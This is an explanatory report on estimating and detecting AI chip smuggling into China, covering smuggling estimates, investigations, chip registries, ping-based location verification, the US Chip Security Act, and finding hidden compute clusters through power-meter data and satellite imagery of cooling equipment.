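Smugglers who use the same false label at both ends of a journey leave no gap between the export and import records. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Four months later they stopped another shipment, declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments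 had come from abroad and were due to continue to another Asian country.

Comparing two countries also misses shipments that take any other route. Sellers began to redirect shipments through Europe and Hong Kong in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). An authority would have to compare many pairs of countries, and smugglers could change routes again before the annual figures came out.

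Records of individual shipments are much firmer evidence, but they cover far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value was about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS also examined Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. These counts include only chips that a document explicitly mentions, and C4ADS considers them almost certainly too low.

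### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

Epoch AI's estimate of the total starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of the H100-equivalents come from two cases, the alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Super Micro (141,000) and the gap at Megaspeed (111,000).

Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected cases. It has to guess how much of the smuggling has been detected. Its median guess is 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of 25% and 33%. It thinks the rate for chips should be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

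The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. A hand calculation gives a similar result. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what sources report is accurate, which reduces the count to about 150,000. If that is 25% of the total, the total is about 600,000, compared with the model's median of 530,000.

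Changing only the detection rate in this calculation gives about 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. The model's 90% interval for this part is almost the same, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the range comes from the detection rate, which no one can measure directly. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same point in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% is under the water.

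Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had found about 70 to 100 distributors and spoken to a few dozen of them. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, to allow for buyers who arrange everything privately and whom journalists are unlikely to find. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

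The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of all AI compute in China.

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but less so than if they were fully independent. Some cases appear in both, and both rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The combined range is also probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either method alone because averaging two random draws pulls the results toward the middle, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Averaging also would not correct the estimate if both methods were wrong in the same direction.

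Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro case as separate. In December, prosecutors brought a new indictment that connects Megaspeed to that scheme, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). If the two cases involve some of the same servers, the case list counts those servers twice.

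Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, used a similar approach to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives the median figures as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
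| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | – | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Tavenner says in the introduction to the interview that smugglers took "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source, which could be either of two estimates in the table. Epoch AI's 466,000 is the better match because it counts physical chips, whereas Zakaria's 452,000 is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to 378,000 chips. Either estimate is the middle of a very wide range, and Epoch AI's interval runs from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million chips.

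### How investigators found the known cases

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for American export controls. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the bureau finds leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. Prosecutors seldom reveal which of these sources provided the first lead in a case, but the charges show which signs investigators could have noticed.

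In March 2026, prosecutors charged a cofounder of Super Micro and two other men with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the front company had nowhere to store or use that many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, which would need nearly 100 megawatts at Scher and Thiergart's rate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. An investigator can check whether a company that buys that many chips owns or rents a data center of that size, and question the company if it doesn't.

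Inspections were less reliable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the defendants used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". An inspector who counts boxes, or even looks inside them, may therefore record chips as present when they are in another country. Switching the machines on and reading the chips' identification numbers would be safer. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) points out that the prosecutors have yet to prove their allegations.

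Suppliers sometimes see warning signs before the government does. One broker's $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company was so large that NVIDIA required an on-site inspection. NVIDIA also stopped shipments to Megaspeed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. In another case, from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

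A supplier usually knows only its own customers. An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and Oreskovic reports that Huang told a Senate committee the leaks probably came from NVIDIA's "customer's customer's customer". Suppliers are also not always neutral sources. Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees over exports of servers to China (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*), and in October US officials reportedly found gaps in the company's checks on customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Any chip count starts with sales records from companies like these, so an authority should compare them with the records of the factories and the buyers.

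Journalists found many of the other cases by talking to sellers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling in 2024. Interviews work in China because dealers there need to attract customers and can trade openly. They would work much less well against a government or company building a secret cluster for its own use.

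US officials have hidden location trackers in the packaging of some server shipments and occasionally inside the servers, according to a Reuters report summarized in Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025). *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) reports that they did this only with shipments already under investigation. The trackers can help prove a case, but investigators first need another reason to suspect the buyer.

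All these leads concern a particular buyer or shipment. An authority can learn from a national or worldwide total that it has a problem, but it needs records of individual chips to know whom to question.

### A registry of individual chips

A chip registry would supply such records. It would record each chip's serial number and owner when the chip leaves the factory, and the owner would report every sale, move or failure. The draft treaty's register of clusters would include serial numbers, and its authors also want to track new chips from production. More modest proposals build on export controls. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, recommends a central registry alongside remote checks of chips'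 locations.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require less reporting than the CNAS proposal, under which suppliers would have to report every sale. According to CSIS, the bill would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. A supplier that didn't look for such evidence would have little to report.

A registry would make the subtraction much more useful because the result would be a list of serial numbers and their last known owners instead of an uncertain total. An authority could also compare the registry with the register of clusters. This would reveal a company that had bought 3,200 H100s and registered no cluster, even if its data center could not be seen from above.

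Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an owner's entry lists 100,000 chips, but 3,200 of them are somewhere else. If inspectors pick 93 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The owner may claim that the missing chip failed, but the owner should have reported the failure before the inspectors arrived.

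The main weakness, which smugglers already exploit, is that the person who reports a sale may lie about the buyer. Front companies can also split a large purchase among themselves. A Chinese dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and 16 orders of 200 would be enough for the 3,200-chip cluster. The registry would therefore have to record who ultimately owns each buyer. C4ADS found ownership hard to trace even for Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of hardware.

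A registry that started now would also have gaps where it matters most for a treaty, because it would depend on owners to register the chips they already have and on governments to report what their own factories make. These gaps are smaller for a domestic regulator or an export-control agency. For them, a notification rule for new sales looks worthwhile, since it needs no new technology and sellers already have most of the information on file. Until someone checks, though, each entry would show only where the owner says a chip is.

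## Checking where a chip is

An owner can move a registered chip without updating the register. Location verification checks the registered location remotely, usually by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close to the computer that sent the message.

### Distance from delay

The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. It also needs a chip with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the chip. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to forge it. A check has four steps:

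1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The chip returns the signed number, and the landmark stops the timer.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.

The number is new each time, so nobody can record an answer in advance. The signature prevents another computer near the landmark from answering in the chip's place.

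Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

If signing takes almost no time, a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An authority that doesn't know the signing time can treat it as zero, which may make the maximum too large but never too small. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per ms, so a very cautious authority would use 1,500 km.

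Suppose a company registers its chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 20 ms by fiber, or 13 ms by radio. A chip in Johor should answer in a few milliseconds, and a reply that fast rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Relaying the messages through Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the messages would still have to travel to the chip and back.

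An authority can narrow the area further by using several landmarks. Each measurement gives a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. If two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and the chip is at most 600 km from each, it is in the overlap of their circles, which is about 200 km wide and 660 km long. The circle around a third landmark off to one side could exclude much of that length.

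The circles are larger than they need to be, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. For example, if a chip is 300 km from the landmark but connected by 450 km of cable, and the equipment adds 1 ms, the round trip takes 5.5 ms and the calculated maximum distance is 550 km. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the delay from traffic but not the extra time from the cable's indirect route.

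Kohls and Diaz (2022) reported a median error of under 100 km in their experiments. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the best accuracy to expect is about 20 miles (32 km). An extra 32 km adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so even a slight delay matters.

An owner can also delay the replies deliberately, but this only makes the circles larger, and the true location stays inside them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the range of possible locations could then be suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe. Network congestion can have the same effect for a while, so an authority should be more suspicious of a delay that persists over many tests.

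An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show which country a chip is in, except near a border, but not which building it is in. If an owner registered 10,000 chips at one data center and moved 3,200 of them to a warehouse ten miles away, the moved chips would probably still pass the check. The method therefore suits an export-control agency better than an authority looking for hidden clusters within its own country.

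Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another check that might help, in which systems regularly confirm to one another that they are still together. This check would show the 3,200 chips as missing from their group. An owner could still pass the check by moving the whole group, though that is harder to do unnoticed.

### How the alternatives compare

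CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026) assesses the main options: physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. One kind of geolocation uses GPS satellites, one infers a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and one is the timing method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. Feldgoise summarized the report in the interview with Tavenner.

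Under the report's criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timing method meet all four. The others are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. A video, for instance, does not show where it was filmed. GPS is much more precise than timing, but IAPS considers it easier to falsify.

The CSET researchers compared the costs of the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. This makes sense because a server can test every chip every day, whereas inspectors have to travel. The result should not depend much on any single cost assumption, but all the scenarios use the same model of how smugglers behave and how often each method works. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would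 probably cost less than $1 million.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads when chips turn up in the wrong place, and to force smugglers to spend money on defeating the checks. Feldgoise says the extra cost could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. He also says the timing method has serious limitations and recommends adding physical inspections, especially to follow up leads.

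### What NVIDIA has built

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers run the tool and can use the results in audits by BIS, the US export-control agency.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a narrower version of the policy, under which cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

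NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, but Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more than that. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement may not apply to a buyer that claims to need the chips for its own work, and a front company could easily make that claim.

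Older chips are a larger gap in coverage. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about itself. NVIDIA supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. That would exclude the 3,200 H100s in the worked example, which belong to an earlier generation.

The H100's hardware can probably support the timing method, since *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. But someone would have to install the software on chips already in use, and a smuggler has no reason to cooperate. NVIDIA could offer future updates only to chips that pass the check, though an owner who can manage without updates could ignore the requirement.

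Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, submitted to a Senate committee on December 3, that "no company alone can stop smuggling". NVIDIA has also said that it will keep checking chips at customers' sites.

### Copied keys and silent chips

The timing method shows where the private key is, which is normally where the chip is. If someone extracted the key, a small device near the landmark could answer while the chip ran in another country. According to Voltgrid News, an opponent with enough resources could fake an approved location, and copying keys is the most direct way.

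How much this matters depends on how the keys are protected. If each chip has its own key and extracting it means attacking the hardware, someone hiding 3,200 chips has to carry out 3,200 successful attacks. A flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of one model would be much worse. A state is more likely than a reseller to have the skills for either kind of attack, so the method is more reliable against commercial smugglers than against a government breaking a treaty.

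A much easier response is to disconnect the chips. The authority then learns nothing about where they are, but it can see that they have stopped responding. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips, and in a normal week 2% don't respond because they are broken, switched off or in storage. The authority therefore expects about 2,000 chips not to respond. If the owner has diverted 3,200 of the chips and disconnected all of them, the authority finds about 5,100. In this example, a diverted chip is 50 times as likely not to respond as one that hasn't been diverted.

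A network failure could make thousands of chips stop responding at once even if their owner has done nothing wrong, so the authority should start by asking the owner for an explanation. An honest owner can reconnect the chips or show them to an inspector. If the owner can do neither, the authority has a good reason to investigate, and it knows which serial numbers to look for.

A chip's failure to respond is much weaker evidence if its owner may have a good reason to keep it offline. Some military and commercial clusters have no internet connection for security reasons, and an authority would have to inspect these in person. A failure to respond is also no evidence if the chip never had the verification software, so the authority needs a list of chips that should respond and a rule that sets how often. Location verification can show that a chip has left its registered place, but it is much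 less likely to show where the chip went.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes NVIDIA, has opposed mandatory tracking. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, told the magazine that NVIDIA's private response was "yeah, of course we can do this".

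Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports that Foster has no written record of NVIDIA's statement, and NVIDIA did not comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, since NVIDIA already uses it on many chips, but it does not show that tracking works on older chips or against owners who resist.

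The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could also give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the requirements, replies that modern AI chips already include attestation, which cloud companies use to check that nobody has tampered with their customers' work. It says adding location would take only a software update.

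This reply is mostly convincing for the timing method, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. Any added software can still contain mistakes, so outside experts should test it before a government makes it mandatory.

Foreign buyers may worry more about control, and may buy elsewhere if they suspect that an American chip contains a backdoor (a hidden way in) or a switch that could disable it from abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that NVIDIA sees location tracking as part of the same trust problem, even though the timing method needs no backdoor.

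The Center for AI Safety says that companies would run the checks themselves and tell the government only after they had confirmed a diversion. That should reassure some buyers, but the authority would depend on a company that may not want to report its own customers. As a compromise, the company could keep the routine results and let the authority audit them, which is roughly how NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence.

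Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The scale objection is weaker against occasional checks than against constant tracking, but the context objection is correct. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as three separate things to verify. An authority needs other records to verify the user and the purpose, since a customer can rent a chip without moving it.

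### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill would have required location verification within 180 days and then a study of further security features.

Later versions of the Chip Security Act gave companies more time and more options. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, ping-based verification and other mechanisms the Commerce Department might approve. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), has a similar list and a one-year deadline. A June amendment (US House of Representatives,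 2026) would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

Under the March version, the Commerce Department could accept audits alone, without ever requiring a ping. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness, given that prosecutors say smugglers have already shown inspectors dummy servers. The department could fix it by requiring surprise audits in its regulations. The March version also requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, so the dispute over feasibility could affect what companies must do.

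The act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act and two other export-control bills to it. Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

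All three are in the negotiated text released on December 8, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post. Both chambers still had to vote on it, but Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Even if the act passes, it will be of limited use to an authority looking for unregistered compute. The March version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and is meant to detect illegal diversion to countries such as China. It would not require location checks on a cluster inside the United States.

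## Looking for sites by electricity use, heat and satellite images

Chips moved from their registered location still need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. An authority can look for the electricity use in power companies' records, and for the heat or the cooling equipment in satellite or aerial images. How well either method works depends mostly on how much power the chips draw.

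### From chips to megawatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but its server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from the rating of NVIDIA's eight-chip server, 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.28 kW per chip. Training jobs use about 80% of that, roughly 1 kW, and cooling adds 30% to 110%. If cooling adds 60%, the meter records about 1.6 kW per chip, and the 3,200 chips in the worked example draw about 5 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s gives a lower estimate for the same 3,200 chips, a little under 4 MW, because it leaves out most of the cooling.

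Five megawatts is the average electricity use of about 4,300 American homes and most of what a typical feeder (a line from a local substation to its customers) carries. A load of that size is less unusual among factories. Parshall's inspection counts imply that about 21,000 American commercial and industrial sites average more than 1 MW and about 700 average more than 16 MW. Interpolating between the two gives roughly 3,000 sites above 5 MW.

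The largest AI campuses are far bigger. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW of IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment without its cooling. It put Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The IT power needed for 3,200 H100s is about 4.7 MW, less than half a percent of New Carlisle's capacity.

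Newer chips do the same work with less power. Estimates for individual sites, such as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Google Omaha* (2026), give both power and computing speed. Based on these estimates, the table shows how much power 3,200 H100-equivalents would need with each site's mix of chips.

| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 2.1 kW | 6.7 MW |
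| NVIDIA H100 servers | 1.45 kW | 4.7 MW |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1.27 kW | 4.1 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.19 kW | 3.8 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 2.7 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.81 kW | 2.6 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 1.4 MW |

A cluster of Huawei chips would therefore be much easier to notice than an equally fast cluster of the chips used at Abilene. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, the power needed for a given computing speed will fall to a tenth in about five years. The worked example would then draw about 0.5 MW, about as much as 400 homes.

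The largest sites are becoming easier to spot because they use more power. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing speed has doubled every seven months, too fast for more efficient chips to keep power use from rising.

### What electricity companies can see

A company that wants another 5 MW normally has to ask the utility for it, so the utility learns who wants the power and where. Some utilities publish this information. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW for its first Colossus site and had requested another 150 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A building that already has a large supply may not need a new connection, and then the authority has to rely on meter readings.

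About 85% of commercial meters in the United States record use every hour or every 15 minutes. These readings show both the size of a load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, whereas a busy AI cluster runs around the clock and has a load factor close to 1. Parshall found only six buildings with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9 among 796 that averaged more than 50 kW.

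A high, flat load is weaker evidence of a cluster than that result suggests, because the sample was mostly ordinary buildings. Refineries, smelters and chemical plants also run day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines and data centers without AI chips. An authority would have to compare the meter readings with other records, such as a factory's output or its permits. It could then visit, for example, a company that uses 5 MW continuously but has no obvious product.

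The chips could also share a meter with a large factory. Parshall assumes that an authority would notice a cluster that used at least a fifth as much power as the rest of the site, but might miss a smaller one. A 5 MW cluster could then go unnoticed only at a site that averages more than about 25 MW. Extrapolating from Parshall's counts gives about 400 such sites in the United States, few enough to inspect every one.

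These counts probably leave out data centers, since Parshall assumes that owners have already declared them. That is a large gap in practice, because an ordinary data center already has a flat load, strong cooling and a good reason for both. Putting 3,200 AI chips in one hall of a 50 MW building would barely change its load or cooling. An authority can use electricity records to list data centers, but it still has to find out what is inside them.

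All this depends on access to the meters, which is much easier for a domestic regulator than for a foreign government. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers less than households, though privacy law may still restrict what an authority can collect. A country that wanted to hide a cluster could also falsify the readings, so Parshall's results apply only where the authority can trust the data.

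A site that generates its own power may not show up on a utility's meter, but large generators leave other records, including reports of monthly output and emissions.

### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Utilities have years of experience looking for loads much smaller than 5 MW, partly because cryptocurrency miners and cannabis growers often steal electricity. Cryptocurrency mines are particularly similar to AI computing sites because both are rooms full of processors that run continuously.

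Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found 13,827 sites where cryptocurrency miners used electricity illegally between 2020 and August 2025, according to the exchange MEXC, which relayed the utility's count. TNB uses smart meters and AI to look for suspicious patterns of use. Parshall separately cites 5,133 electricity thefts that TNB detected through smart meters from 2021 to 2025. Even if all of those thefts were by miners, they would account for little more than a third of the total, so TNB must have found most of the sites in other ways.

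These two figures show that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads, but they don't show how many innocent customers TNB investigated or how many mines it missed.

British Columbia is a clearer example of the method. Cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, used an energy balance, which compares the electricity entering part of the network with the total on customers' meters. If more goes in than the meters record, and normal losses don't explain the difference, someone is probably stealing power. BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to narrow down the locations. Parshall estimates that at the peak there were about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each, and reports that BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

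An energy balance detects only electricity that bypasses the meter, so it would miss a hidden AI cluster whose owner pays the bill. Chelan County in Washington State is a better precedent for that case. In 2018, the utility there looked for homes whose electricity use had risen sharply and stayed high. It found cryptocurrency mines in some of them, and disconnected or fined customers who exceeded the capacity of their connection.

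Researchers at South Ural State University in Russia report 98% accuracy for a method that identifies cryptocurrency miners from smart-meter data, according to www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025). The figure comes from the developers, not from inspection records. Even a 2% error rate would produce mostly false alarms in a search of ordinary homes. In a city with 100,000 households and 100 miners, the method would correctly flag about 98 miners and wrongly flag about 2,000 other households.

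### Error rates for an AI cluster

Large clusters are easier to search for by electricity use because few customers use as much as 5 MW. Parshall tested a simple screen on real records from 804 meters at 14 sites, mostly campuses. It flagged any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. Before any cluster was added, it flagged 17 of the 804 meters, a false-positive rate of about 2%. Parshall then added a constant load to the records to simulate a cluster. The screen missed 17% to 26% of clusters at sites whose own load was one to five times the cluster's.

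A flag is therefore roughly 35 to 40 times as likely at a site with a hidden cluster as at one without. If the same rates held for the roughly 3,000 American sites above 5 MW, an authority would have about 60 false leads to check, which seems manageable. The smallest clusters that matter under the draft treaty have 16 H100s. Parshall counts 1.22 million accounts with a large enough load for one, and the same rate would produce about 26,000 false leads.

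The sample included only six industrial meters, so the true rate for large factories could be quite different. The six-month wait also means that a 90-day training run would be over before the screen flagged anything. A shorter wait would probably produce more false alarms. Parshall also tried requiring the load factor to rise. This reduced the false flags from 17 to four but missed 46% to 69% of the clusters the simpler screen had caught.

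More frequent power readings might show what the chips are doing. During training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then exchange results, and their power use often dips at some point in each cycle. In the three jobs Parshall examined, a cycle took 10 to 16 seconds, and the power use of 16 chips rose and fell by 2 to 8 kW. An instrument that takes a reading every second can show these changes, which are too fast for a meter that reports every 15 minutes.

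Parshall added the power traces of these jobs to grid recordings from the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Power lines usually carry electricity on three wires, called phases. When all 16 chips drew from one phase, the detector found the training rhythm in almost every hour. When they drew evenly from all three, it mostly lost the rhythm among the other loads. (Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices, where these tests appear.)

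A real cluster of 3,200 chips would use all three phases, but it is 200 times as large as the 16-chip setup. Parshall found that, on a line carrying about 5.5 MW, one of the jobs had to be only 9 to 11 times larger for the detector to find it in 80% of hours. The rhythm of the worked example should therefore be easy to detect, unless the operator smooths it out. Scaling up from 16 chips adds some uncertainty, and none of the recordings came from pretraining a language model.

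The rhythm could help distinguish a training cluster from a mine or an inference service, neither of which produced a steady rhythm in Parshall's models. But searching a whole country for it would produce too many false alarms. Parshall set the detector to produce about one false alarm a day on each feeder, and in a few tests it produced many more. Even at one a day, the roughly 200,000 feeders in the United States would produce about 6 million false alarms a month. An authority would do better to install a fast monitor near a site it already suspects.

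### Reading satellite images

Epoch AI's data center project shows how much outsiders can learn about AI sites from public images and documents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the 13 American sites the project began with. It now covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

Epoch AI learned from a New York Times report that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. The researchers knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and then for buildings that resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta site in Ohio, they came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

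Analysts can identify a modern AI data center in satellite images by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation. The cooling equipment is usually rows of boxes with fans on the roof or beside the building, and the generators also stand in a row. A warehouse can be just as large, but it has trucks and loading bays around it. The features vary from place to place, and in China and the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors.

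The researchers then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. He says the team can use the site's power to estimate its computing speed and cost.

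At one building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Calculating the capacity from the towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, gives about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Its cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the reference value where other evidence was available for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same references, so the errors at new sites may be larger. Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

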